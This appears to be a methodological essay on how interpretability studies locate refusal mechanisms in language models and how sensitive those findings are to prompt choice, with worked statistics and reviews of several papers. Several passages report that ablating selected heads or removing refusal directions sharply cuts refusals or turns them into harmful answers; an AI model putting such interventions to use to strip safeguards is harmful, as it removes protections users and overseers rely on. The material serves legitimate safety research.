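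Head 17 in layer 17, written L17.H17, has a very different rank on each measure.

| Measure | Prompt pairs | Rank of L17.H17 |
|---|---|---|
| Output attribution | 24 | 149th of 1,152 |
| Output attribution | 120 | 292nd of 1,152 |
| Directional intervention | 24 | 6th |
| Activation swapping | 120 | 1st of the 10 heads tested |

These rankings can all be correct. A head in the middle of the network may have little direct effect on the output but still influence later heads that affect it directly. Frank calls L17.H17 a gate and the later heads amplifiers. When Frank set the gate's activation to zero, output attribution fell for five of the six later heads tested and rose for the sixth. In a small control on 20 pairs, zeroing the gate weakened the later heads by 10.5 per cent on average, compared with 3.9 per cent for random heads at similar depths.

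The gate's own effect is small, with a necessity of 1.13 per cent and a sufficiency of 0.34 per cent. It is very unlikely to be noise, since none of 10,000 random sign reversals gave as high a combined score. The gate ranks first in the table, but only among the ten heads that Frank took from the top of the directional ranking. A head that works through some other direction could have a larger effect and never be tested by swapping.

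The score may also partly reflect the topic. An answer about the Berlin Wall is unlikely after a question about Tiananmen Square even if the model answers both questions freely, so any head that carries information about the topic could have a positive necessity. This probably doesn't explain everything L17.H17 does, because the head attends to the sensitive word in political prompts but to punctuation in the controls. A head that only passed on the topic would presumably attend to "Berlin Wall" as well.

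### Which ranks change with the prompts

To measure sampling noise, Frank drew 2,000 bootstrap samples from the 24 pairs and compared the top ten heads in each sample with the original top ten. The average Jaccard index was 0.66 for output attribution and 0.92 for directional intervention. Two lists of ten have an index of 0.67 if they share eight heads and 0.82 if they share nine, so the attribution list typically lost about two heads and the intervention list usually lost one or none.

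A bootstrap reuses the same prompts, so it cannot test how results change with different ones. When Frank repeated the directional ranking on sets of 32 and 120 pairs, the top three heads stayed the same, but about half of the heads ranked 7th to 20th changed. L17.H17, in sixth place, was just above the unstable part of the list. The candidates for the swapping test came from this ranking, so a different prompt set could have changed which heads were tested, even if the gate was still among them.

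Results were less stable in other models. In a Llama model, the candidate head was in layer 13 with 16 prompt pairs but in layer 27 with 120. In Llama-3.3-70B, the candidate head from output attribution was in layer 77, while the one from a screen based on encoded versions of the requests was in layer 26.

The top heads also depend on how the measure is defined. Frank recomputed output attribution in Qwen with four definitions of the difference between a refusal and an answer. Three used the model's own answer to each control and gave the same top five heads. The fourth assumed every answer started with "The", and its top five shared only two heads with the others, an index of 0.25. The rankings of all the heads still correlated above 0.98. Most of the more than a thousand heads do very little, so a high correlation across all of them can hide a large change in the few that a paper would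 report.

The balance between attention heads and MLPs also depends on the prompts. In Qwen, MLPs contributed about 23 per cent of the direct push towards refusal on the varied set of 120 pairs, and about 61 per cent on prompts about a single topic. A researcher who used only the single-topic prompts would probably attribute refusal mainly to MLPs.

### Altering one head and altering ten

Internal measures do not show whether a head controls the reply. Frank tested this in Phi-4-mini, where head L13.H7 ranked first in both the directional and the swapping tests. The model responded to harmful requests with different groups of heads altered, and human annotators judged 33 replies from each condition without knowing which condition they came from.

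| Heads altered | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| L13.H7 alone | 32 |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |
| Older mixed group of 26 heads | 14 |

The annotators agreed on 194 of the 198 replies, so the labels are reliable. The result for the single head comes from only 33 replies, so it is compatible with a fall of up to 15 percentage points. Even so, the best candidate in the internal tests has at most a modest effect by itself, while the ten heads together have a very large one.

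The experiment did not alter ten randomly chosen heads for comparison, so part of the large effect could be general damage, since a garbled reply would count as a non-refusal. But altering 26 heads did not have a larger effect than altering ten, which is hard to explain if damage simply grows with the number of heads. In Gemma-2-2B, altering all the selected groups of heads at once reduced refusals only from 30 to 29 out of 30, according to an automatic classifier, although zeroing the gate had weakened two of the three later heads tested.

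### Political questions and harmful requests

Frank studied two types of refusal, but there are no published results for heads located with both types in the same model. The Qwen analysis used political questions, while the analyses of Phi and Gemma apparently used harmful requests. In Phi and Gemma, the same head ranked first in both the directional and the swapping tests, whereas in Qwen a different head ranked first in each. This could be due to the model or the type of refusal, and only running both prompt sets on the same model would separate the two explanations.

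Another problem is that Qwen rarely refuses the political questions. An automatic classifier counted nine refusals among 120 replies, eight of them about Tiananmen Square. In a related run, two human raters counted 22 and 44 refusals. The model answered all the questions about Hong Kong and the origins of COVID factually, and its replies about Tibet were half factual and half slanted, according to automatic labels. The ranking of heads therefore averages over many prompts that the model answers. L17.H17 may help produce any departure from a plain answer, including refusal, evasion and propaganda.

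Models also differ in how they respond to the same political content. For an earlier study, Frank collected 128 answers in Chinese from four models. An answer could have several labels, so a model's percentages can add up to more than 100. Qwen2.5-7B produced propaganda in 94 per cent of its answers. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 78 per cent and was evasive in 41 per cent. GLM-4-9B answered accurately 88 per cent of the time and refused the rest, while Phi-4-mini was evasive in 59 per cent of its answers and accurate in 34 per cent.

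Yet Frank's earlier study, *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), showed that researchers can read political sensitivity from the activations of all four models. A probe's accuracy can be worthless as evidence, so the argument depends on a careful test. The probes separated 24 political prompts from 24 controls perfectly at every layer tested. But probes that separated food from technology were also perfect, as were probes trained on the political prompts with randomly shuffled labels, from layer 3 of Qwen3-8B onwards. With 48 prompts and 4,096 numbers per prompt, a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling.

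Frank therefore trained probes on five political topics and tested them on a sixth. Average accuracy at the best layer ranged from 93.8 to 100 per cent across eight models. In a similar test on held-out prompts, shuffled labels gave about 50 per cent, which is chance. Some topics have only one or two sensitive prompts, so differences between models mean little, but the overall result is well above chance.

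Frank concludes that recognising sensitive content is a separate step from choosing a response, and that the second step varies with the developer, the model and the language of the prompt. If this is right, researchers could find the same recognition components with two prompt sets even when the model refuses one set and deflects the other.

The earlier study compares political and harmful content within the same models, but it uses directions instead of heads. The two directions were almost orthogonal in models from three developers, with a cosine of about 0.05, but had a cosine of 0.93 in the early layers of a model from a fourth developer. These directions come from differences in content, whether or not the model refuses, so they do not show whether the two types of refusal use the same heads.

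### Safety regions from ten datasets

Li, Su and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of prompt dependence in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* They used ten sets of harmful prompts with several published methods for finding "safety regions", the weights, neurons or layers supposed to be responsible for safe behaviour. If such regions exist, developers could protect them while training a model for a new task.

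- SNIP and Wanda score individual weights. SNIP estimates how much a weight affects the loss on refusals, and Wanda how much it affects the output of its weight matrix. Each keeps the highest-scoring 1 to 9 per cent.
- SafeNeuron scores whole rows or columns of a weight matrix by how much the model's internal representation changes without them. It keeps those that score highly on harmful requests consistently.
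- NLSR first trains a small set of additional weights, known as LoRA weights, to make the model safer. It then simplifies them and keeps the largest 20 per cent.

For each method, one of the ten sets was the dataset from the original paper, and the other nine were samples from one large collection. The overlap score is the number of components found with all ten sets divided by the number found with at least one. Li and colleagues then repeated the search with ordinary instructions, removed the resulting "utility" components from every safety region, and computed the score again.

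| Method | Unit | Overlap of ten regions | After removing utility components |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows and columns | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR, Llama and Qwen | LoRA weights | 0.39–0.45 | 0.08–0.09 |
| NLSR, Mistral | LoRA weights | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The ranges cover different models and, for SNIP and Wanda, different cut-offs. Apart from NLSR in Mistral, the scores lie between 0.28 and 0.72. Li and colleagues conclude that current methods do not find a stable region independent of the dataset.

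The ideal score of 1 does not allow for sampling noise, and the measured scores are far above chance. Ten random sets, each containing 1 per cent of the weights, would have almost no weights in common, whereas SNIP's score at this cut-off was 0.29 in Llama-2-7B.

For the same model and cut-off, Wanda's score was 0.57, about twice SNIP's. Removing a weight changes the output of its matrix by the size of the weight multiplied by its input, so a large weight tends to rank highly under Wanda whatever the prompts are about. The utility test supports this explanation. Removing the top 1 per cent of utility weights lowered Wanda's score by 46 per cent, to 0.31, and SNIP's by 31 per cent, to 0.20. Much of Wanda's apparent stability comes from weights that also matter for ordinary instructions.

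Removing every weight that ordinary instructions use could remove an essential part of refusal. A model has to understand a harmful request before it can refuse it, and some weights may serve both purposes. The remaining weights could be mainly borderline ones rather than a purer version of the safety mechanism, and we would expect borderline weights to vary between datasets.

NLSR's near-zero score in Mistral is harder to interpret, because the method trains new LoRA weights before selecting any. LoRA represents a change to the model as the product of two small matrices, and many different pairs of matrices have the same product. Two training runs could therefore make a similar change to the model with different matrix entries, which would lower the overlap score.

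### New samples and new sources

Li and colleagues varied the order in which they added the datasets, which helps to separate the effect of sampling from the effect of changing the source. For SafeNeuron in Llama-3-8B, the overlap fell by 3.3 per cent when they added the ninth sample from the large collection last, and by 23.7 per cent when they added the original dataset last. Measured with a text-embedding model, the nine samples were almost identical in average meaning, and the original dataset was slightly different.

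A region can thus seem to have converged after nine samples from one source, until a tenth dataset from elsewhere shows that it has not. The experiment does not show what made the original dataset different, which could be its topics, phrasing or length.

In a further test, each dataset covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. For SNIP and Wanda, datasets with more similar content gave more similar regions, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. These correlations come from only five kinds of harm, or ten pairs of datasets, and some are not statistically significant. For SafeNeuron, tested on 12 kinds of harm, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28, so similarity of content explains little of the variation in its regions.

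The choice of prompts also affected results for larger units. Li and colleagues tested SafeLayer, which looks for a block of neighbouring layers in two stages. The first stage compares activations to find the layers where harmful and ordinary requests begin to separate. It found much the same layers with all ten datasets. The second stage multiplies the weights in a candidate block by a constant and counts how many harmless requests the model then refuses, on the assumption that the count peaks when the block contains exactly the safety layers. Li and colleagues could not reproduce the published results for this stage. With three sets of harmless requests, the peaks in Llama-3-8B were at layers 13, 16 and 28.

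The layers where harmful and ordinary text separate change little with the dataset, but the layers whose scaling most affects refusals depend on it. This fits Frank's distinction between recognising content and choosing a response.

### NeST and a 90 per cent overlap

Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, report a much higher figure. NeST is a safety-training method that changes only a small number of MLP neurons. To select them, the researchers record each neuron's highest activation across the tokens of a prompt, then train a linear probe on these values at every layer to separate harmful prompts from benign ones. They keep neurons whose probe weight is positive and unusually large for the layer. In the main experiments, this means more than three standard deviations above the average.

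Behrouzi and colleagues ran this selection with two collections of harmful prompts, CatHarmfulQA and one from LLM-LAT, and kept the benign prompts the same. Across ten models, the Jaccard index between the two resulting sets of neurons averaged 90.2 per cent and ranged from 83.9 to 94.9. They take this as evidence that the neurons respond to harmfulness in general rather than to one dataset.

Behrouzi and colleagues also repeated the selection on the same data, but trained the probe with a different random seed. The average overlap was only 76.8 per cent, with a range of 63.3 to 90.5. In nine of the ten models, a new seed changed which neurons were selected more than a new collection of harmful prompts did. They attribute the changes to neurons near the cut-off and to neurons that duplicate one another.

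As Frank's shuffled labels show, a probe with many more inputs than prompts has many equally good solutions, and its random starting weights can determine which one it reaches. If both runs in the dataset comparison started from the same weights, as a fixed training set-up would suggest, that may explain part of their 90 per cent agreement. Two research groups with different prompts and different seeds should probably expect an overlap below 77 per cent.

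The shared benign prompts may also raise the figure. They come from Natural Reasoning, a collection of reasoning questions, so they differ from the harmful prompts in subject and style. A neuron that responds to everyday requests but not to exam-like problems could help the probe separate harmful from benign prompts with either harmful collection. The test therefore shows that the selection is stable when the harmful prompts change and the benign ones stay the same. A harder test would use a second set of benign prompts that is closer in style to the harmful ones.

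Training the selected neurons reduced the average share of jailbreak prompts that produced an unsafe answer from 44.5 to 1.1 per cent across ten text-only models. This shows that changing these neurons is an effective way to make models safer, but it is weaker evidence that they produced refusals before the training, because the training could have given them that role.

### Why one study finds instability and the other stability

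In Li and colleagues' experiments, SafeNeuron is the closest counterpart to NeST because both select neurons instead of single weights. The two methods still differ in almost everything that could affect the overlap.

| | SafeNeuron, ten-dataset test | NeST, two-dataset test |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Rows and columns in attention and MLP matrices | MLP neurons |
| Basis for selection | Effect of removing the neuron | Weight in a probe |
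| Harmful prompts | Nine samples from one source and one set from another | Two collections |
| Benign prompts | Not used in the selection | The same in both runs |
| Overlap measured | Shared by all ten regions | Shared by two sets |
| Result | 0.48–0.62 | 0.84–0.95 |

The number of datasets matters a great deal. Suppose every dataset finds the same 90 neurons plus 10 that no other dataset finds. Any two sets share 90 neurons out of 110, so their index is 0.82. All ten sets still share 90, but together they contain 90 + 100 = 190 neurons, so the joint score is only 0.47. In general, if any two sets have index *J* and each set's extra neurons are unique to it, the joint score for *n* sets is

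$$J_n = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{n}{2}\left(\frac{1}{J} - 1\right)}.$$

On Qwen2.5-7B, which both studies tested, NeST's index of 0.839 would become a joint score of about 0.51 with ten datasets, close to SafeNeuron's actual 0.48. The assumption is artificial, since borderline neurons will often appear in several sets, in which case the joint score would usually fall less. Still, 0.84 and 0.48 could describe about the same degree of stability. A joint score can never be higher than the index for any pair among the same sets, so comparing the two figures directly exaggerates the disagreement.

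The number of datasets may not explain all of it. After removing utility neurons, Li and colleagues found that, even in pairwise comparisons, the region from the original dataset overlapped less with the other nine regions than those nine did with one another. NeST has no equivalent step. It contrasts harmful with benign prompts, which should exclude neurons that respond equally to both, but a neuron that responds differently to them can still matter for ordinary instructions.

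A more important difference is that NeST selects neurons that help to recognise harmful text, while SafeNeuron selects neurons whose removal changes the model's internal representation of a harmful request. Neither criterion measures refusal directly. NeST's result is therefore compatible with a stable set of neurons for recognising harm and a less stable set of components for refusing. Neither overlap test includes a transfer test, so the safety regions may work equally well despite their low overlap.

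### Refusal and sycophancy circuits in one model

*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) avoids one of the problems in Frank's design by studying two behaviours, refusal and sycophancy, in the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each behaviour, it takes a known direction and uses EAP-IG to find the earlier edges that produce the model's activation along that direction. It searches separately for the later edges that carry the effect of steering to the output.

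For refusal, a circuit of 699 edges out of 260,956 reproduced 99 per cent of the activation along the direction that the researchers had removed. Disabling the 3,000 highest-scoring edges reduced the share of harmful prompts that the model refused from 94 to 20 per cent, while disabling random circuits of the same size hardly changed an internal measure of refusal. Restoring only the activation along the refusal direction, with the 3,000 edges still disabled, recovered 94 per cent of the loss in the internal measure. This is much stronger causal evidence than an overlap score, and it includes the random control that is missing from the Phi experiment.

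Sycophancy needed larger circuits. A connected circuit for a direction computed from the prompt needed 16,451 edges to pass the researchers' 85 per cent threshold for faithfulness. A circuit of 14,656 edges for a direction computed from the model's responses reached 77 per cent faithfulness.

The comparison runs for refusal and sycophancy also differ, so refusal may not simply be more localised. For refusal, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu removed the direction from the whole network. For sycophancy, they replaced the activation along the direction with its value from a run in which the instructions asked for a non-sycophantic answer. When they compared the two instructions without altering any activation directly, a circuit needed 200,000 edges to reach 83 per cent. The choice of comparison can therefore change the size of a circuit more than tenfold for the same behaviour and model.

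The search method also made a difference when the prompts, comparison and output measure stayed the same. The researchers built one refusal circuit in two stages, before and after the direction, and another with a single search from input to output. Both had 10,699 edges. The model refused 91 per cent of harmful prompts with only the two-stage circuit active, 52 per cent with only the single-search circuit active, and 98 per cent when intact. A single-search circuit made only of complete paths from input to output needed about twice as many edges to be equally faithful.

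Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu warn that the refusal direction depends on the data, the formatting, the layer, the token positions and how activations are averaged. They also note that EAP-IG depends on the baseline and the path between the two inputs, and that the high-scoring circuit it returns is not unique. They do not measure these limitations. Their refusal direction comes from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, so the 699 edges are a circuit for refusing harmful requests of that kind.

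## How to design and report a sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis repeats a localisation under different elicitation choices and measures how much the result changes. The procedure below uses attention heads and refusals as its example, but it also works for neurons, edges and directions, and for other behaviours.

1. State the claim and the range of prompts it should cover, for example "English requests that this model declines because they are harmful or because nobody knows the answer".
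2. Write several prompt families for each type of refusal. Cross the choices, so that every type appears with every phrasing, comparison set and output measure.
3. Run the model and confirm that it refuses the eliciting prompts and answers the comparison prompts.
4. Set aside some whole families for testing.
5. Find the most important heads separately in each remaining family.
6. Measure the overlap between families. Compare it with the overlap between two halves of one family, as Feldhus and colleagues did for grading circuits, and between random sets of heads.
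7. Switch off the heads found with one family and measure refusals in the others, including the families from step 4.
8. Let the model write full replies during these interventions, to check that more than the first token changes.

Crossing matters because elicitation choices tend to vary together. If every harmful request is an order and every unanswerable one is a question, a difference between the two sets of heads could come from the type of refusal or from the grammar. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) addresses a similar problem in personality tests for language models by varying five parts of the prompt in balanced combinations and working out how much of the variation in the answers comes from each. Only the persona is supposed to affect the answers, so the effects of the other four parts are artefacts.

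Son and colleagues used a small crossed design, with questions in matched sets of four. A larger one could also show whether phrasing matters for one type of refusal but not for another.

### Why more prompts from one template do not help

Suppose researchers want to know a head's average score over many phrasings. The score on prompt *j* of family *f* is

$$S_{fj} = \mu + b_f + w_{fj},$$

where μ is the average over all possible families, *b<sub>f</sub>* is the family's deviation from that average, and *w<sub>fj</sub>* is the prompt's deviation from its family. Let σ<sub>b</sub> and σ<sub>w</sub> be the standard deviations of these two terms. Averaging *n* prompts from one family reduces the variance of the *w* part to σ<sub>w</sub>²/*n*. But all *n* prompts have the same *b<sub>f</sub>*, so its variance stays at σ<sub>b</sub>². Averaging over *F* independently chosen families divides both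 parts by *F*:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{S}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{F} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Fn}.$$

A larger *n* reduces only the second term. The table shows the standard error, which is the square root of this variance, for σ<sub>b</sub> = 0.2 and σ<sub>w</sub> = 0.5.

| Templates | Prompts per template | Total prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.08 |
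| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.065 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.025 |

One hundred prompts from ten templates give a better estimate than 1,000 prompts from one. With a single template, the standard error cannot fall below 0.2, however many prompts are used. A researcher who treated the 1,000 prompts as independent would report a standard error of 0.5/√1,000, or about 0.016, which is too small by a factor of nearly 13. The researcher could not detect the mistake from the data, because σ<sub>b</sub> cannot be estimated from a single template.

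Researchers can estimate the standard error of the mean by averaging the scores within each family and dividing the standard deviation of those averages by √*F*, where *F* is the number of families. With ten families, a 95 per cent confidence interval extends 2.26 standard errors either side of the mean. With two, it extends 12.7, so testing two phrasings gives almost no information about phrasings in general, even if the two differ clearly from each other.

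The formula assumes that the families are a fair sample of the phrasings the claim covers. Ten paraphrases by the same writer may be too similar, which would make σ<sub>b</sub> look too small. The formula also applies to a single head's score, whereas a ranking depends on differences between heads. If a new phrasing halves every head's score, the ranking stays the same.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) extends the formula to other sources of variation, such as the model that judges the replies. In its applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 per cent smaller than the corrected ones. On a safety benchmark, wording accounted for less than 0.5 per cent of the variance, while the choice of judge accounted for 43.8 per cent. These figures describe scores for replies, so a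 change of wording might still alter which heads produce the replies, but they are a good reason to measure σ<sub>b</sub> instead of assuming that it is large.

### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists have known about this problem since 1973, when Herbert Clark described the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells his main illustration, a thought experiment by Edmund Coleman. Two experimenters want to compare nouns with verbs. Each picks a few nouns and verbs at random and tests them on many people. They reach opposite conclusions, both statistically significant, because their tests allow for differences between people but treat the chosen words as if they were the only nouns and verbs.

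Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, illustrate the statistical problem with a cat food test. A tester compares two recipes over 28 days and records 56 meals from only seven cats. Since each cat has its own tastes, these meals are much weaker evidence about cats in general than meals from 56 different cats would be. Similarly, prompts from one template are weaker evidence about prompts in general than the same number of prompts from different templates.

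After Clark's paper, psycholinguists began to expect evidence that a result held across words as well as across people. At first they ran a separate test for each. Forster and Dickinson simulated such tests in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that, in extreme cases, either test alone could produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives. Researchers now usually fit a mixed-effects model, which estimates variation across words and people together.

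Barr and colleagues add that such a model must let the effect vary as well as the baseline. In a refusal study, one phrasing may raise a head's score for every type of refusal, which does not distort a comparison between types. But a phrasing may also change the difference in score between harmful and unanswerable requests. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect while optimizing power* reports false-positive rates of up to about 20 to 50 per cent when an analysis ignores variation in the effect. If both types of refusal use the same phrasings, researchers can calculate the difference within each phrasing and treat those differences as the data.

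The closest precedent is research that locates mental functions in the brain. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, judged that 63 of 100 randomly selected brain-imaging experiments should have allowed for variation between stimuli. They reanalysed several datasets this way and found that the standard method had inflated the test statistics by 50 to 200 per cent in most of them.

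Their simulations also show that collecting more data can make the problem worse. With moderate variation between stimuli, the correct analysis reduced the standardised effect by 17 per cent for 16 participants and 64 stimuli, but by 67 per cent for 64 participants and 16 stimuli. Extra participants make the result more precise for the chosen stimuli, but they don't make those stimuli more representative. Similarly, filling one template with more names makes the result more precise for that template without making the template more representative.

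### Paraphrases that change the meaning

A new phrasing is useful only if the request stays the same. "Write a sample phishing email for staff training" is not a paraphrase of "Write an email that tricks a colleague into revealing a password", because the purposes differ and a model may reasonably answer one and refuse the other. Messing requires prompt variants to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. By this standard, asking for a yes-or-no verdict instead of a rating is a separate factor in the design.

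In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) kept a paraphrase only if it passed two filters. A language model had to rate its intent at least 4 out of 5 for similarity to the original, which removed changes of meaning. The Jaccard index between the words of the two versions also had to be below 0.3, which removed near copies. On the 47 paraphrases in their test, removing a refusal direction had 75 per cent of the effect it had on the original wording.

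Researchers also have to check that the model still refuses. Foo and Lee decided in advance that a model had to refuse at least 70 per cent of harmful requests and answer at least 80 per cent of benign ones. Two of their five models failed, and they marked those results. A single reply per prompt is a weak basis for this check. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that researchers who sample only one reply can mistake random variation for an effect of the prompt.

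Discarding the prompts that a model answers can also bias the comparison between wordings. If the model refuses 95 per cent of the orders but only 50 per cent of the questions, the remaining questions are probably the more blatant requests. Keeping only requests that the model refuses in both forms makes the comparison fair, but the findings then apply only to those requests. The report should therefore give the share of prompts discarded from each family.

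### Held-out families and full replies

If researchers split their prompts at random, the same templates and topics end up in both halves. A direction that depends on a template will then pass the test on the held-out half. Holding out whole families of prompts avoids this, but only for the factor that defines the families, such as template or topic.

Foo and Lee's experiment shows the difference. They turned harmful requests into speech, paired each with a benign request on the same subject, and computed a refusal direction at several layers of models that accept audio. They measured refusal as the margin at the first token between the logits of typical refusal openings and typical compliant ones. In Qwen2.5-Omni, they fitted the direction on some categories of harm and tested it on four others, including drugs and fraud. Removing the direction at layer 16 lowered the margin by 7.10.

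The effect therefore extends to new categories of harm. But the benign prompts all came from a bank of templates, while the harmful ones were in ordinary language. When Foo and Lee recomputed the direction with natural benign prompts from XSTest, the effect fell to 1.79. Holding out categories of harm could not have revealed this drop, because every category was compared with templated benign prompts. The claim about location was less affected than the claim about size, since the effect at layer 8 was only 0.03 with the natural prompts.

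The choice of control also matters. Removing random directions changed the margin by at most 0.02 at any site in the main test. Removing directions computed from two sets of benign prompts, which differ in content but not in harmfulness, changed it by 0.47 on average and by up to 1.89, slightly more than the effect with natural benign prompts. Like the probes Frank trained on shuffled labels, these benign-prompt controls provide a more realistic baseline than zero.

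A large change in the margin may leave the reply unchanged. Foo and Lee removed the direction from four models, generated full replies, and used a classifier to check whether refusals had become harmful answers.

| Model | Margin before | Change in margin | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
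| DeSTA | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

The starting margin may explain much of the contrast. Subtracting the change from it would leave Ultravox and DeSTA above zero, still leaning towards refusal, although the two columns come from separate runs. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the sign of the margin matched the judges' labels for 97 per cent of replies with margins more than 3 from zero. When the direction was removed, it matched for only 70 per cent of replies to harmful requests. First-token scores are therefore least reliable near zero, where they often end up after a successful intervention.

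### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Researchers study how a model with 1,152 attention heads refuses harmful requests and questions nobody can answer. They keep the 20 highest-scoring heads for each family of prompts and use the same number of prompts for every localisation, so the split-half figure is comparable with the other figures.

| Sets of heads compared | Average Jaccard index | Heads in common, out of 20 |
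|---|---|---|
| Two halves of one family | 0.70 | 16.5 |
| Two phrasings of one refusal type | 0.62 | 15.3 |
| Two refusal types with one phrasing | 0.30 | 9.2 |
| Two random sets | 0.009 | 0.3 |

The split-half overlap of 0.70 shows that the method mostly finds the same heads when the examples change. Rewording the requests lowers the overlap to 0.62, a difference of about one head. If the split-half values vary by 0.08 or more from one split to the next, the researchers can report that they found no clear effect of phrasing on the list. That result would not show that phrasing has no effect, or that the shared heads have the same function under both phrasings.

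Changing the type of refusal replaces about 11 of the 20 heads, far more than new examples do, so the list clearly depends on the type. Different heads can belong to the same pathway, so this doesn't show that the model has two refusal mechanisms. The two lists share nine heads, which is far more than chance would produce, but that alone doesn't show that those heads are a core of refusal. If the heads for addition also share eight with each refusal list, most of the nine are probably used for many tasks, not specifically for refusal.

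These claims need a transfer test. For example, researchers could switch off each set of heads and measure how many percentage points the refusal rate falls.

| Heads switched off | Harmful requests | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Found with harmful requests | 60 | 45 |
| Found with unanswerable questions | 20 | 50 |
| Random, from the same layers | 3 | 3 |

The harm heads are 90 per cent (45/50) as effective on unanswerable questions as the heads found with those questions. The heads found with unanswerable questions are 33 per cent (20/60) as effective on harmful requests as the harm heads. The harm heads evidently affect something that both types of refusal depend on, even though the overlap between the two sets is only 0.30. Switching off the nine shared heads alone would show whether they cause this effect. The researchers would also check that the model still answers ordinary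 questions properly, to rule out general damage.

Real circuits can show the same pattern. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) sorted inputs into frequency bands and found that circuits overlapped more within a band than between bands. This looked like specialisation, but the difference was only 0.51 to 1.56 times the standard deviation of the overlap between draws. In all five models, circuits transferred better from low-frequency to high-frequency inputs than in the other direction, by 4.7 to 20.4 percentage points. The low-frequency circuits contained most of the edges in the high-frequency ones, so the circuits were partly nested.

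### Is 0.8 a good minimum?

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose a minimum of 0.8 for the mean pairwise Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Applying this threshold would be better than reporting no stability figure, but a fixed threshold has different consequences for circuits of different sizes.

If two circuits of *k* components each have *d* components that the other lacks, their index is

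$$J = \frac{k-d}{k+d},$$

which is at least 0.8 when *d* is no more than *k*/9. A circuit of 100 edges can change 11 of them and still pass, while a circuit of 20 heads can change two. Two circuits with fewer than nine edges have to be identical. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the circuits that Méloux and colleagues found with different search settings had between 3 and 33 edges, so the threshold would allow no replacements in the smallest and three in the largest.

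Very large circuits have the opposite problem, because even random ones would pass. Two random sets that each contain a fraction *p* of all components have an expected index of about *p*/(2 − *p*). This is 0.009 for sets of 20 heads out of 1,152, but 0.82 for sets that contain 90 per cent of the components.

How prompts are resampled matters more than the exact threshold. A bootstrap only reuses the original prompts, so a circuit from one template could score 1.00 and still change completely under another phrasing. To test stability across phrasings, researchers should resample whole families of prompts. They need a reasonable number of families, because resampling three gives only a handful of different combinations.

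A score relative to both reference points would be more informative than a fixed minimum:

$$J_{\text{relative}} = \frac{J - J_{\text{baseline}}}{J_{\text{split-half}} - J_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

In the invented example, with random sets as the baseline, this gives 0.88 for phrasing and 0.42 for the type of refusal. If the baseline were instead circuits for an unrelated task, whose overlap with the refusal circuits was 0.20, the figures would be 0.84 and 0.20. The result for phrasing barely changes, but the apparent similarity between the two types of refusal falls by more than half.

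### Other measures of agreement

Méloux and colleagues note that an index weighted by importance might reveal a stable core among fluctuating weak edges. One option is

$$J_w = \frac{\sum_e \min(|a_e|, |b_e|)}{\sum_e \max(|a_e|, |b_e|)},$$

where *a<sub>e</sub>* and *b<sub>e</sub>* are the scores of component *e* in the two circuits, with zero for a missing component. Suppose both circuits contain an edge with a score of 10, and each has one other edge, not shared, with a score of 1. The ordinary index is 1/3, but the weighted one is 10/12, or 0.83. If one family produces larger scores overall, researchers should rescale the scores first.

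Containment is the share of the smaller circuit that lies inside the larger one, so it does not penalise a difference in size. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports both containment and the Jaccard index for circuits from different random seeds. For indirect object identification, the median containment was 0.93, but the median Jaccard index was only 0.53. The paper also divides the Jaccard index by its expected value for random circuits of the same sizes. This ratio was 205 for indirect object identification and 45 for a code documentation task, even though the code task had a higher Jaccard index (0.76). The ratio depends heavily on how small the circuits are relative to the whole graph, so it is good evidence that the overlap is not due to chance but a poor measure of how closely the circuits agree.

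Rank correlation compares the order of all the components, so it needs no cut-off, but the many heads that do almost nothing can dominate it, as they did in Frank's rankings. Rank-biased overlap reduces this problem by giving more weight to agreement near the top of the list.

Any ranking needs a rule for breaking ties. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared the top ten heads of a normally trained model with those of a model in which 75 per cent of the weights were zero. The overlap was high when the software broke ties in a fixed order but fell sharply when they broke ties at random, so much of the agreement had come from the tie-breaking rule.

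Selection frequency measures the stability of each component rather than of the whole circuit. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a study of image models, calls an edge stable if it appears in more than 90 per cent of repeated searches, borderline at 50 to 90 per cent and unstable below that. In a refusal study, frequency across families is more useful than frequency across resamples. A head selected under all ten phrasings is a good candidate for a general claim, while one selected under only five, all of them questions, may be specific to questions.

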